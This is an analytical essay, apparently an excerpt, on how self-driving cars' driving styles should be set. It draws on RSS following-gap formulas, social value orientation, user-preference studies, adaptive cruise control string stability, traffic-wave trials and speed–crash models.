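The calculation already allows for the front car braking at 8 m/s², so an ordinary car on a dry road can presumably manage any of these figures. Choosing among them means deciding how much to rely on hard braking, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if the driver behind is slow to react. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares the formula to the two-second rule for human drivers. At this speed, two seconds is 60 metres, which is the gap the formula gives if it assumes braking of about 4.8 m/s².

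The guarantee also assumes that the front car brakes no harder than B. If it brakes harder, the cars may collide. Setting B extremely high would remove that danger, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the rear car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², it would need to stay 95 metres back. They argue that regulation should set such figures, because the figures determine what road users may assume about each other.

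Whoever sets the values in the formula for minimum following distance is choosing a driving style for everyone. Suppose another car moves in 50 metres ahead at the same speed. With a 79-metre minimum, the self-driving car brakes until the gap is wide enough, but with a 39-metre minimum it keeps its speed. Passengers might call the first car nervous and the second relaxed, although both use the same formula.

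The minimum gap also determines how much personal style is left. If three owners like gaps of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds, a minimum of 1.3 seconds lets each keep the gap she prefers. A minimum of 2.6 seconds makes all three cars follow at the same distance, so for following, at least, the middle position becomes a common standard.

Researchers have also linked safety limits to driving style. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as separating acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving, and calls these notions "fundamentally *social*" because they depend on what a society accepts. In *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025), a single number sets the most risk that a car may take, and raising it makes the driving more aggressive. The researchers suggest using different values to produce different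 driving styles, so a regulator who set that number would also be influencing the car's style.

### Making the car count other people's costs

A safety check treats every manoeuvre that passes as equally acceptable, however much trouble it causes. The alternative is to make the car weigh that trouble against what its owner gains:

score = owner's reward − (weight × cost to others)

The owner's reward could come from a reward function learned from her driving, while a public authority would set the weight.

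Schwarting and colleagues use a similar formula, in which a driver's utility is cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other driver's reward. The angle φ is the driver's social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much a person cares about others' outcomes relative to their own. Dividing by cos φ gives the other driver's reward a weight of tan φ relative to the driver's own. This weight is 0 at 0°, where the driver is purely selfish, and 1 at 45°, where both people count equally. As the angle approaches 90°, the driver's own reward stops mattering. At −45° the weight is −1, and the driver gains from the other person's loss.

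For the driver in the earlier example, overtaking is worth 1.386 units more than staying behind the lorry. Suppose that overtaking would also leave the driver behind her 2 units worse off, through braking and alarm. If the car gives that loss a weight of 0.5, overtaking scores 1.386 − 1 = 0.386, so the car pulls out. With a weight of 1, overtaking scores −0.614, so the car waits. The decision changes at a weight of about 0.69, or an angle of 35°.

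The units of the learned reward are a problem, however. The 1.386 came from an owner who overtook 80 times in 100. An owner who overtook 95 times in 100 would have a learned reward of 2.94, enough to overtake even at a weight of 1. She would be allowed to cause more trouble because she was more consistent, but her consistency doesn't show that she had more to gain. An authority could instead require cars to count everyone's time in seconds, but that wouldn't capture how frightening a close pass is.

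Schwarting and colleagues used the formula mainly to predict what other drivers would do. In 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, estimating each driver's angle during the merge cut the error in predicting their paths by 25%, compared with a model that ignored interaction between drivers. Treating every driver as selfish cut the error by only 5%, so most of the improvement came from estimating the angle.

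Their results also show why an authority might not want the car to copy how much weight its owner gives to other drivers' interests. Merging drivers were more competitive than the others. In one example, a driver who at first refused to make room dropped back a few seconds later, let the other car in and then closed up again. The car therefore has no single level of consideration to learn from its owner, who may be least considerate at a merge, where it matters most.

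Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could set the car's angle, or that it could vary with the situation. A public weight would depart from their proposal. It could be a minimum, so that an owner could make her car more considerate but not less. Engineers already restrict the range in their own designs. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) keeps the angle between 0° and 90° so that the car will yield to pedestrians when necessary. This also excludes competitive driving, such as trying to stop others overtaking, which some of Sun and colleagues' participants did.

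*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that traffic does best when a car's behavior falls somewhere between wholly selfish and wholly altruistic.

A weight alone isn't enough where lives are at stake, because a large enough gain for the owner could outweigh a serious danger to someone else. It makes more sense to combine the methods, so that the check first removes dangerous manoeuvres and the car then picks the highest-scoring one left. Schwarting and colleagues similarly keep hard safety constraints alongside their weights.

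### Crowding at the limit

Owners may treat a minimum gap as the normal gap. Suppose five owners would choose gaps of 0.8, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 seconds, which average 1.56. A minimum of 1.3 seconds moves the first two up to 1.3 and raises the average to 1.72. But if the other three come to see 1.3 as normal and adopt it too, the average falls to 1.3, which is lower than it would have been with no limit.

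An owner who leaves a 2.5-second gap to the car ahead may find that other drivers keep moving into it. Drivers also tend to do what those around them do, according to *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review that cites research on this going back to 1980. The review also describes a self-driving car that Landolfi and Dragan designed in 2018 to follow the example of surrounding vehicles.

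The evidence concerns people driving by hand, and a car set to a 2.5-second following gap keeps it until someone changes the setting. But a car that keeps learning from its owner could drift as her habits do. The safest response is to set each limit as if every car will drive right at it. If a 1.3-second gap would be fine for a few cars but bad for a whole motorway, the minimum should be higher, though this leaves owners less freedom. Penalising the car for every added burden on other road users avoids some of this difficulty, because there is no limit for cars to cluster at.

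### Lawful but inconsiderate

A car can obey every limit and still be unpleasant to share a road with. It can never let anyone merge ahead of it, or pull out just late enough to make the next driver slow down. Limits strict enough to forbid all of this would also forbid manoeuvres that are sometimes reasonable.

The weighted cost works better than the check here. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) adds a courtesy term for the human driver to the car's calculations, weighted by an angle between 0° and 45°. At 45°, the car counts the other driver's costs as heavily as its own. It would then make room when doing so inconvenienced its owner a little and helped someone else a lot, without needing a rule for every merge.

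However, the car has to be courteous to the right people. Schwarting and colleagues learned their reward functions from motorway traffic, and a car can't learn from that how a close pass affects a cyclist. An authority would have to decide whose interests the car should consider and how much weight to give them, and then find a way to measure effects that the car's sensors don't record.

### Inspecting a learned style

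A driving style stored in a neural network is much harder for an inspector to examine than a menu setting. Pei and colleagues criticize systems that go directly from camera images to controls because it is difficult to verify that they will behave safely in unfamiliar situations, and because copying an aggressive driver's speed can raise the risk of a collision.

With a separate check, the inspector may not need to understand the style, because she can test the check instead of the network. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* claims that RSS works with any decision-making software and that a car using it will never cause an accident. The claim about software is plausible, since the limits apply to what the car does, not how it decides. The claim about accidents depends on the car detecting its surroundings correctly and making correct assumptions about other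 drivers.

A weighted score is harder to inspect, because the result depends on the learned reward as well as the public weight. Simpler styles would help. Liu and colleagues designed STAGE so that a higher style value always means more aggressive driving, which would let an authority cap the value. But manufacturers would have to agree on the scale for a cap to mean the same thing in every make of car.

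Manufacturers could also record how often the check overrides each owner's style. A sudden rise would suggest that the car had learned a bad habit, even if nobody could find it in the network. The record wouldn't reveal bad habits that stay within the limits, so inspectors would still need to measure the gaps and other vehicles' braking on the road.

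## Do people want a car that drives as they do?

A car can learn to copy its owner's driving, but the owner may not want to be driven that way. A driver who often pulls out from behind a lorry into a tight gap might hate it when the car does the same. If people want a different style from their own, even an accurate copy is no use to them. Fitting the car to its owner could still make sense, but the car would have to learn how she wants to be driven, which her own driving may not show.

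### Riding unknowingly in one's own style

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a simple simulator, which had a steering wheel and pedals in front of a classroom projection screen. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course of expressway and city streets, treating the speed limits as they would on a real road. In a later session, the students rode through parts of the course in a simulated self-driving car. The car drove each part in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and the student's own. Nobody told the students that one of the styles was theirs. They rated every ride for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would like it for everyday use.

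In a pilot, one participant recognised a recording of their own driving because the car stopped too early at a junction, as they had done when the brake felt tight. To keep participants from recognising their own driving in the main study, the researchers changed the scenery and the other cars, shuffled the order of the scenes, and smoothed out small sideways wobbles on the expressway.

Each drive received a defensiveness score, an average of measures such as time gap, speed in turns and how early the driver braked for a junction. The styles that students rated highest were more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks.

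Most students nevertheless preferred the style they *thought* was their own. Depending on the task, between 80% and 93% gave it their top rating. The defensiveness scores of the preferred style and the supposed own style had a correlation of 0.86. But between 46% and 67% of students picked the wrong style as their own, and the correlation between supposed and actual style was only 0.40. One student, riding in a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

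The preference for defensive driving was significant in only two tasks: overtaking a slow car while another came up fast in the next lane, and turning left at traffic lights. In a simpler overtake, students on average chose a style more aggressive than their own.

The choices on offer may explain that exception. The defensiveness scores are relative to the students, so zero is roughly the average student. In the simpler overtake, the aggressive car scored −0.77 and the "defensive" car −0.22, both more aggressive than the average student, so someone picking at random would usually have seemed to want more aggression. In the left turn, the cars scored −1.82 and 0.77, so random picking would again have leaned towards aggression. The students chose significantly more defensive driving there anyway, which makes the left turn the study's best evidence.

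The study is small, and 12 of its 15 participants were between 18 and 24. The simulator didn't move, which Basu and colleagues say may have weakened the sense of speed. They learned which of the few styles on offer the students liked best, but not what the students would have asked for. Their main test also seems to count each student's choice on each task as a separate observation. Four choices by one person are hardly independent, so the p-value probably overstates how firm the result is.

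### Who likes their own style

Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, have run variations of the experiment. In *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016), people overtook on a simulated motorway and were later driven in several styles, including their own. *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) gives more detail on this work. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), another DLR group let people adjust the car's style on a screen.

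In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (2022), Peng, Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds had people rate recordings of other drivers. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* (2023), Vasile, Seitz and colleagues studied the question on a real German motorway.

Two larger studies asked people for their views without giving them a ride. Craig and Nojoumian's *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* surveyed people about their own driving and what they expected of a self-driving car. The University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated car* (2019) describes an experiment in which drivers watched videos and rated the car's "personality".

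| Study | What participants did | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Rode in their own disguised style and three others, in a simulator without motion | 15 students | Preferred more defensive driving than their own |
| Käthner and Griesche | Overtook by hand, then rode in their own and typical styles, in a moving simulator | 41, of whom 35 returned to ride | Most preferred a style like their own |
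| Peng and colleagues | Rated a defensive driver, an aggressive driver and a machine-learned style, in a moving simulator | 24 | Found the defensive driver most comfortable |
| Vasile and colleagues | Drove by hand, then rode in a defensive car, on a motorway | 42 Mercedes-Benz employees | Defensive drivers were more comfortable than livelier ones |
| Shah and colleagues | Drove by hand, then adjusted the car's settings, in a moving simulator | 14 | Chose slower driving and larger gaps than their own |
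| Craig and Nojoumian | Answered questions about their own and a car's driving | 352 | Wanted a car less aggressive than themselves |
| University of Michigan | Watched videos of normal and aggressive driving | More than 440 | Felt safer when the car seemed considerate and self-controlled |

The earlier DLR result agrees with Basu and colleagues about the boldest drivers, though it otherwise seems to contradict them. People who overtook with short gaps and strong sideways acceleration wanted to ride with larger gaps and gentler movements. According to Griesche and colleagues, every participant disliked the styles that combined small safety margins with high acceleration. A car that copies its owner's style can satisfy a moderate driver, but probably not one who regularly cuts in close. Käthner and Griesche note that even moderate drivers did not like their own style in every situation.

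Vasile and colleagues' result also fits this pattern. They scored driving from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), using top speed, time gaps and time spent above the speed limit. The car averaged 0.18. The 23 participants whose own style was close to this rated their comfort at 2.26 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. The other 19, who drove less defensively than the car, averaged 1.83. That supports matching the car to its owner, but the difference is small and both groups were comfortable. The mismatch had no measurable effect on how safe participants felt.

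People who didn't want the car's style objected most to its choice of lane. They rated the comfort of its lane choices at −1.21, compared with 0.21 among those who later chose that style. Some complained that the car should have moved left to go faster. An owner might therefore accept a car that brakes more gently than she does, as long as it still overtakes when she would.

Peng and colleagues had participants rate comfort and naturalness separately, and told them that "natural" driving meant driving closest to their own. The 11 participants who scored highest on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive driver about as natural as the defensive one. But their odds of giving a higher comfort rating were still 4.5 times as great for the defensive driver as for the aggressive one. Among the less thrill-seeking participants, they were 3.9 times as great. No participant rode in a recording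 of their own driving, and each human style came from a single driver, so the comparison is partly between two individuals.

Craig and Nojoumian's survey also found a preference for a more cautious car. On a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive), people rated their own driving at 0.48 and the car they expected at 0.38. Each score came from six questions, so the difference is roughly equivalent to moving one answer one step towards caution. Among people who said they trusted AI or self-driving cars, the two scores did not differ significantly. Unlike Basu and colleagues' students, who chose what they believed was their own style, the survey's respondents wanted a car more cautious than they rated themselves. This may be because they distrusted a car they had never ridden in.

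In the Michigan experiment, even drivers who scored low on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability seemed to prefer a car that appeared to have those traits. Safety ratings were 8.9% to 13.8% higher when viewers thought the car had one of them. But a viewer who thinks a car is considerate will probably also think it is safe, so the trait and safety ratings may partly measure the same impression.

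Age complicates the preference for gentle driving. In the experiment by Hartwich and colleagues, older drivers accepted an unfamiliar style that was faster than their own and recorded from younger people. Older drivers may have slowed down to allow for slower reactions, which a self-driving car doesn't need to do. Vasile and colleagues review other studies with conflicting results. In one, younger drivers preferred a defensive style to their own, and in another, older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one.

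Shah and colleagues' results are the newest and appear to be the clearest evidence against copying. Their claim that people often chose styles inversely related to how they drove may be stronger than the data support. If everyone drives with a one-second gap and sets the car to two seconds, then everyone is below the overall average by hand and above it in the car. A similarity measure based on that average would be negative even though nobody's preference relative to other drivers had reversed. The software may also have driven more smoothly than a person on any setting. Following distance is better evidence because participants could adjust it themselves.

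Dong and colleagues found that people preferred a personalised car about three to one. This doesn't conflict with any of the above, because participants compared it with an unpersonalised car and didn't have the option of a gentler version of their own style.

### Why riding feels different from driving

Unlike a driver, a passenger doesn't control the risk she takes. In a 1999 experiment cited by Basu and colleagues, Horswill and McKenna showed 96 drivers videos of traffic and asked half of them to imagine driving and the other half to imagine riding as passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their choices of following distance, overtakes or gaps to pull into. Lack of control may therefore better explain why people want a slower car than why they want a larger gap.

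Hammond and Horswill used similar videos in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour* and found that people with a strong desire for control intended to drive faster and pull into smaller gaps. These people might demonstrate the boldest driving to the car and also be the most uneasy about letting it drive that way.

However, *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (2020) casts doubt on video tasks as a measure of how risky driving feels. It compared risk ratings from people who drove a rural route, rode along it or watched it on video. Experiments on bends even suggest that control has the opposite effect. People who controlled the car's speed took the bends more slowly than passengers who were judging a driver's speed.

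A driver also knows what is coming and tenses for a bend before turning the wheel, while a passenger looking at a phone notices it only when the car leans. That helps explain why passengers get carsick more often than drivers. The students in Basu and colleagues' study felt no motion, so people in a real car might want even gentler driving than the students did. Vasile and colleagues' participants seemed aware that driving feels different to a passenger. On a five-point scale from calm to sporty, they rated their own driving at 2.62 but thought a passenger would rate it at 2.90.

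A manoeuvre can also alarm people just because they don't understand it. The car in Vasile and colleagues' study sometimes overtook on the right, only where German rules allowed it, but most participants didn't know those rules. People who later chose the car's style rated the safety of these overtakes at 2.60 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the others rated it at 0.45.

If surprise is the problem, a copy of the owner's driving should help, because she can predict what she would do. But many of the students in Basu and colleagues' study failed to recognise their own style, so an owner might find a copy of her driving less familiar than a gentler style that matches how she thinks she drives.

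Some of the wish for caution may come from distrust of the machine. *In the Passenger Seat*, by Hartwich, Schmidt and colleagues, notes that giving control to an automated system raises safety concerns, and that people's reactions depend partly on how much they already trusted the system. Among Craig and Nojoumian's respondents, those who trusted the technology were the ones who didn't ask for a significantly gentler car. An owner who comes to trust the car might therefore want a cautious style in the first month and a brisker one a year later.

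### What the car should learn from

One remedy is for the car to copy its owner's driving but more gently. Craig and Nojoumian describe a 2015 project by Butakov and Ioannou, who recorded one 27-year-old's daily trips over four months and assumed he would want a more conservative version of his own driving. But applying the same correction to everybody would slow down drivers who were already happy with their own style.

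Käthner and Griesche estimated the correction instead. Each participant had overtaken 25 times in each of three situations, and the researchers used these drives to predict which style the person would most like to ride in. To score a style, they took the number of times people called it the best of the rides they compared, subtracted the number of times people called it the worst, and divided the result by the number of times people rated it. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

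| Traffic in the left lane | Most popular single style | Style predicted for each person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| A car doing 140 km/h | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| A car doing 160 km/h | 0.23 | 0.48 |

The prediction helped little when the lane was empty but a good deal when another car was in it. That makes sense, since drivers differ most in how much room they leave other people. Käthner and Griesche studied 35 people and do not report testing the prediction on anyone else. Still, the result suggests that demonstrations can reveal what an owner wants, even if the car shouldn't copy them.

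Asking owners to demonstrate the style they *want* works less well. Vasile and colleagues had people drive normally on the way out and then, on the way back, drive as they would like an automated car to drive. Average aggressiveness fell only from 0.38 to 0.36, which was not a significant change (p = 0.27). Yet after riding in the much more defensive car, 26 of the 42 named its style as one they would choose. They could name more than one style, so they didn't necessarily reject their own, but the result suggests that people can't easily tell while driving what they will like as passengers.

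Interventions have an advantage here because the owner decides to intervene while she is riding. Once she takes over, she is driving again, with the control that makes higher speeds feel comfortable. The car should therefore learn from when she intervened and whether she wanted it to go faster or slower, and give less weight to how she drove afterwards. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, for instance, some aggressive drivers took over on clear roads and then exceeded the car's speed. Their first press on the pedal showed that they found the car too slow, but not that they wanted it to go as fast as they then drove.

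If an owner corrects the car only when its driving is far from what she wants, it may stop adjusting before it reaches the style she prefers. Suppose she keeps a 1.2-second gap when she drives but would like 1.8 seconds when she rides. She brakes if the car's gap is below 1.4 seconds and presses the accelerator if it is above 2.6, and the car changes its gap by 0.1 seconds after each correction. If the car starts at 1.0 seconds, it settles at 1.4 after four corrections. If it starts at 3.0 seconds, it settles at 2.6 after four.

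In both cases, the car settles at a gap she will barely tolerate. Copying her driving would leave the gap 0.6 seconds too short. Learning from her interventions leaves it either 0.4 seconds too short or 0.8 seconds too long, so in this example it gets closer to the gap she wants than copying does only if the manufacturer starts with a small gap.

The car could find the middle of her range by asking about rides that she didn't interrupt. Vasile and colleagues' participants rated 2,544 moments, about 61 each, and gave only 9% of them a negative comfort score. A system that learned only from interventions would have missed nearly everything they liked. An owner won't rate that many moments on her commute, but she might occasionally say which of two following distances she preferred after trying both.

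### Several people in one car

Only the person in the driver's seat can demonstrate or intervene, so a car that learns from behaviour learns nothing directly from passengers, who may want a quite different driving style. In Craig and Nojoumian's survey, men on average wanted a car with an aggressiveness of 0.44, and women 0.34. The gap between a couple with those preferences would be about as large as the gap between the average respondent's own driving and the car they wanted.

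Lionel Robert, one of the Michigan researchers, imagines a shared car that connects to a rider's phone as they get in and adopts the driving style they like. This works for one rider, but when a family of four rides together, someone still has to decide whose preferred style the car uses.

When braking and taking bends, the car could reasonably suit the most sensitive person in it, because nausea is worse for that person than losing a few seconds is for the others. The same rule is harder to defend for overtaking, where one nervous passenger could keep everyone behind lorries for the whole trip. If the car had a control that passengers could reach, the people in it could settle when to overtake among themselves, as they do now.

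In a supervised system, the person in the driver's seat needs the final say on anything that could lead to a fine or a crash, at least when he wants the car to be more cautious. An owner who isn't in the car has a weaker claim to decide how it drives. If she lends it to her son, she might reasonably cap his speed, but her preference for how it takes bends shouldn't apply. None of the studies in the table above asked two riders with different tastes to agree on a style, so there is little evidence on which rule people would accept.

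### When the car changes what people want

The students in Basu and colleagues' study spent about four minutes in each style on the expressway tasks and less than two on the city ones, whereas an owner may ride in the same car for years and get used to how it drives. After one motorway trip, Vasile and colleagues' participants trusted automated systems slightly more than before, whether or not the car's style resembled their own. Many then chose a style far more defensive than the one they had demonstrated. The ride may have changed their minds, but it is impossible to tell because the researchers didn't ask them to choose a style beforehand.

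If tastes do adapt, a car that learns from interventions could change the preference it was supposed to learn. Suppose the owner who wanted a 1.8-second gap adapts, so that each month her preferred gap moves a quarter of the way towards the gap her car keeps. If her car settled at 1.4 seconds, she would want about 1.5 seconds after six months. If it settled at 2.6, she would want about 2.5. In both cases she would be nearly satisfied, and the manufacturer could claim that the car had learned her taste.

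The speed of that change is invented, and people may adapt more slowly or not at all. Some may grow more irritated with a style the longer they live with it. Shah and colleagues call for research that follows preferences over time. A useful study would give similar owners different starting styles and check whether their preferences differed a year later. Until someone does this, a manufacturer can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that it chose the right default. If it started every car with a short gap, its customers might come to prefer short gaps, and their driving records would then seem to justify the choice.

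## What one car's style does to everyone else

If a manufacturer's default gap shapes what its customers come to like, it also helps determine how many cars a motorway can carry. Each car in a lane takes up its own length plus the gap in front of it, so

cars per hour = 3600 ÷ (time gap + car length ÷ speed)

The second term is the time a car needs to travel its own length. For a 5-metre car at 30 m/s (108 km/h), that is about 0.17 seconds. A lane of such cars carries about 3,090 cars an hour with one-second gaps and about 1,660 with two-second gaps, or 46% fewer.

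A defensive style can also delay other drivers. On a half-empty road it delays no one, but at a full bottleneck, a car that leaves an extra second's gap in front of it makes everyone behind it a second later. If 600 cars are queuing behind it, the delays add up to ten minutes, though no driver would notice their own second.

The short gap carries a different risk, a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h when the one in front brakes at 6 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. With a two-second gap, she stops 15 metres short of the other car. With a one-second gap, she hits it at a closing speed of 32 km/h. A self-driving car that reacted in half a second would also stop 15 metres short with a one-second gap, so automation could make short gaps much less dangerous.

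This makes a common limit harder to choose than it seemed when safety was the only concern. Two of the minimum gaps calculated earlier with the RSS formula, 1.3 and 2.6 seconds, correspond to about 2,450 and 1,300 cars an hour. A regulator who chose the longer gap for safety would nearly halve the lane's capacity.

### How one touch of the brake spreads

The capacity formula assumes that everyone drives at a steady speed, but speeds rarely stay steady in dense traffic. Suppose a driver briefly slows by 10 km/h. If each car behind slows a little less than the one in front of it, the disturbance dies out, and engineers call the line of cars string stable. If each slows a little more, the disturbance grows until somebody far back has to stop for no reason they can see. This creates a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road.

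Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They drove each one behind a car that changed speed in a set pattern, fitted a mathematical model to the following car's response, and used it to work out whether a line of such cars would be stable. For all seven, the line would be unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

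In a follow-up road test of one model, seven identical cars followed a leader at 80 km/h with cruise control set to the shortest following distance. When the leader slowed by about 10 km/h, the last car slowed by 40 km/h, and its cruise control switched off because the car had fallen below the system's minimum speed. On average, each car slowed about 23% more than the one ahead.

It would be natural to blame the short gap, but the model shows that the car's response matters as well:

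acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − wanted gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The wanted gap is a fixed distance plus *T* seconds of travel. The weights k₁ and k₂ say how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. If the sensors had no delay, a line of these cars would be string stable when k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2. (Real sensors do have a delay, which makes stability harder to achieve.)

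For the model in the road test, the shortest setting has a *T* of 0.82 seconds and scores 0.59. The longest has a *T* of 2.05 seconds but scores only 0.74, because the car also reacts less than half as strongly to differences in speed. It would have scored 1.61 if the car had kept its stronger response at the longer gap. In Gunter and colleagues' simulations, disturbances still grew on the longest setting, though much more slowly. For two of the seven models, the setting made almost no difference.

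An owner who picks a long gap therefore can't assume that she is helping the traffic behind her. The manufacturer decides how the car responds at that gap, and she can't judge the response because she never sees its effects seven cars back. The car couldn't learn about those effects from her interventions or from her answers about which drive she preferred.

*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier test of a 2015 electric car, found that a moderately long line of string-unstable cars could still damp some disturbances. The tests of the seven models didn't include human drivers, who may amplify disturbances even more. Those cars are now eight years old and all ran factory settings, so the results don't describe current software or a style learned from an owner.

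### One calm car among twenty

A single car can also stop a wave. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around and told the drivers to follow the car ahead without falling behind. Waves soon appeared, although the track had no junctions, lane changes or slow vehicles. One of the cars then switched to a calmer style, staying close to the traffic's average speed instead of speeding up and braking with the others.

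In experiment A, software controlled that car's speed and an observer told it what speed to aim for. In experiment B, a trained human drove the car in much the same way. In experiment C, the software estimated the right speed from the car's own recent speeds. The table compares traffic once a wave had formed with traffic during the best period after the car's driving style changed.

| Change across all cars | Experiment A | Experiment B | Experiment C |
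|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −81% | −50% | −55% |
| Fuel use | −43% | −22% | −28% |
| Hard braking | −99% | −76% | −74% |
| Cars per hour | +14% | +10% | −3% |

Small changes in speed strongly affected the result. In experiment A, traffic flowed best when the observer set the car to 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s, the car was slightly faster than the surrounding traffic, so it kept catching up with the car ahead and having to brake, and the wave came back. Hard braking rose from 0.12 to 2.5 events per car per kilometre. Twenty other drivers would notice a 2 km/h increase that the car's owner would barely feel.

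But the track exaggerates the problem. Stern and colleagues told the drivers to concentrate on closing any gap, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Nobody could change lanes. According to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026), the waves were also about ten times as dense as on a real motorway.

### A hundred cars in Nashville

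In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville with 100 specially equipped cars. Fortune (2022) reports that these cars held a steadier speed than the cars around them and did not rush to close gaps. According to the project's main paper, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central planner used live traffic data to send each car a target speed over the mobile network, and software in the car adjusted its cruise control accordingly.

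The most detailed result comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which used roadside cameras to track the vehicles around a single car during one morning rush hour. Over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car, the variance in speed was half what it was in front. The effect was strongest in the first 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back. That is a large distance for one car in one of four lanes to affect, but the result covers only one car on one morning, and traffic behind a car can differ from traffic in front for reasons unrelated to how that car drives.

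Other cars in the trial used controllers that had learned by trial and error in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes these controllers, and Ji and colleagues credit their field test with cutting carbon dioxide by 12 to 16%. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, a project page by one of the researchers, reports that traffic density fell by 8%. That would be an improvement if the same number of cars were getting through, but density would also have fallen if fewer cars had set out that day.

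Ji and colleagues have since estimated how much smoother driving could cut carbon dioxide emissions on the same motorway. They took nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data and replaced each car's stop-and-go path with the smoothest one that covered the same distance in the same time. If a car could drop up to 0.1 miles (160 metres) behind its original path, emissions fell by 10 to 14%, depending on the lane. The reduction for lorries was roughly twice as large. These reductions are calculated, as no car drove the smoother paths.

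A gap of 160 metres is also much longer than most owners would tolerate in a traffic jam. Ji and colleagues warn that large gaps encourage other drivers to cut in and impatient ones to tailgate, and both happened in earlier field tests. The drivers behind the owner also benefit from the smoother traffic, but she has to watch other cars cut in ahead of her. If she presses the accelerator whenever a gap opens, a car that learns from her interventions will learn to close gaps, which is what the drivers on the circular track were doing when the waves formed.

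This is a reason other than safety to have the common standard. Owners will probably underuse a style that mostly benefits strangers if the choice is left to them. But public limits could achieve much the same if they covered how a car responds to braking as well as how closely it follows, and the Nashville trial tried to influence traffic with only 1 to 3% of the vehicles. None of this research measured crashes. Benedetto Piccoli, Jonathan Sprinkle and Daniel Work all worked on the cruise control tests, the ring-road study, the one-car result and the 2026 estimate, so a trial by an unrelated group would be valuable.

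### What a little more speed costs

Crashes are the main external cost of speed. Göran Nilsson, a Swedish traffic researcher, summarised the relationship in what is now called the power model:

fatal crashes after ÷ fatal crashes before = (average speed after ÷ average speed before)⁴

If traffic on a road becomes 10% faster, fatal crashes rise by a factor of 1.1⁴, or about 46%. Nilsson used a power of 3 for fatal and serious crashes together and a power of 2 for all injury crashes, which would give increases of 33% and 21%.

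In 2009 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik re-analysed the evidence and found that the power depended on the type of road. The power for fatal crashes was about 4 on rural roads and motorways but about 2.6 in towns, where the estimate was much less certain.

| Change in average speed | Fatal crashes, power of 4 | Fatal crashes, power of 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% slower | −19% | −12% |
| 5% faster | +22% | +14% |
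| 10% faster | +46% | +28% |

Elvik later argued that an exponential curve fits the data at least as well as the power model. Under that curve, each extra km/h multiplies crashes by the same factor whatever the starting speed, whereas in the power model an extra 5 km/h has a larger effect at 50 km/h than at 100 because it is a larger percentage increase. In both models, a small increase in speed has a disproportionate effect on crashes.

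Suppose a child runs into the road just far enough ahead for a car doing 50 km/h to stop if it reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s². A car doing 55 km/h with the same reaction time and braking travels further before it starts to brake and has more speed to lose, so it reaches the child at 28 km/h.

The power model is based on the average speed of everyone on a road, so it must be applied carefully to one owner's style. If one owner in ten chose to drive 10% faster, the average speed would rise by 1% and fatal crashes by about 4%. Each of those owners would save about a minute on a 20-kilometre trip at 110 km/h. The model also counts all deaths, including those in the faster car. Many of the victims on a motorway may be people who chose the speed, while more of those in a town will be pedestrians.

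### Is it safer to keep up with the traffic?

Drivers who exceed the limit often say that holding everyone up would be more dangerous. If they are right, a speed offset could be a courtesy to other drivers, and a car that strictly obeyed the limit would also put them at risk.

Whenever one car passes another, someone may change lanes badly, and a car that matches the speed of the traffic around it is involved in fewer passes. Suppose the next lane carries 20 cars per kilometre. If a car drives 10 km/h slower than that traffic, 200 cars pass it every hour. If it drives 10 km/h faster, it passes 200. At the same speed, it passes no cars in that lane and none pass it.

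The best-known evidence is David Solomon's 1964 study, which compared crash reports from American rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic. He found that drivers near the average speed had the fewest crashes per mile, while the slowest and fastest drivers had far more.

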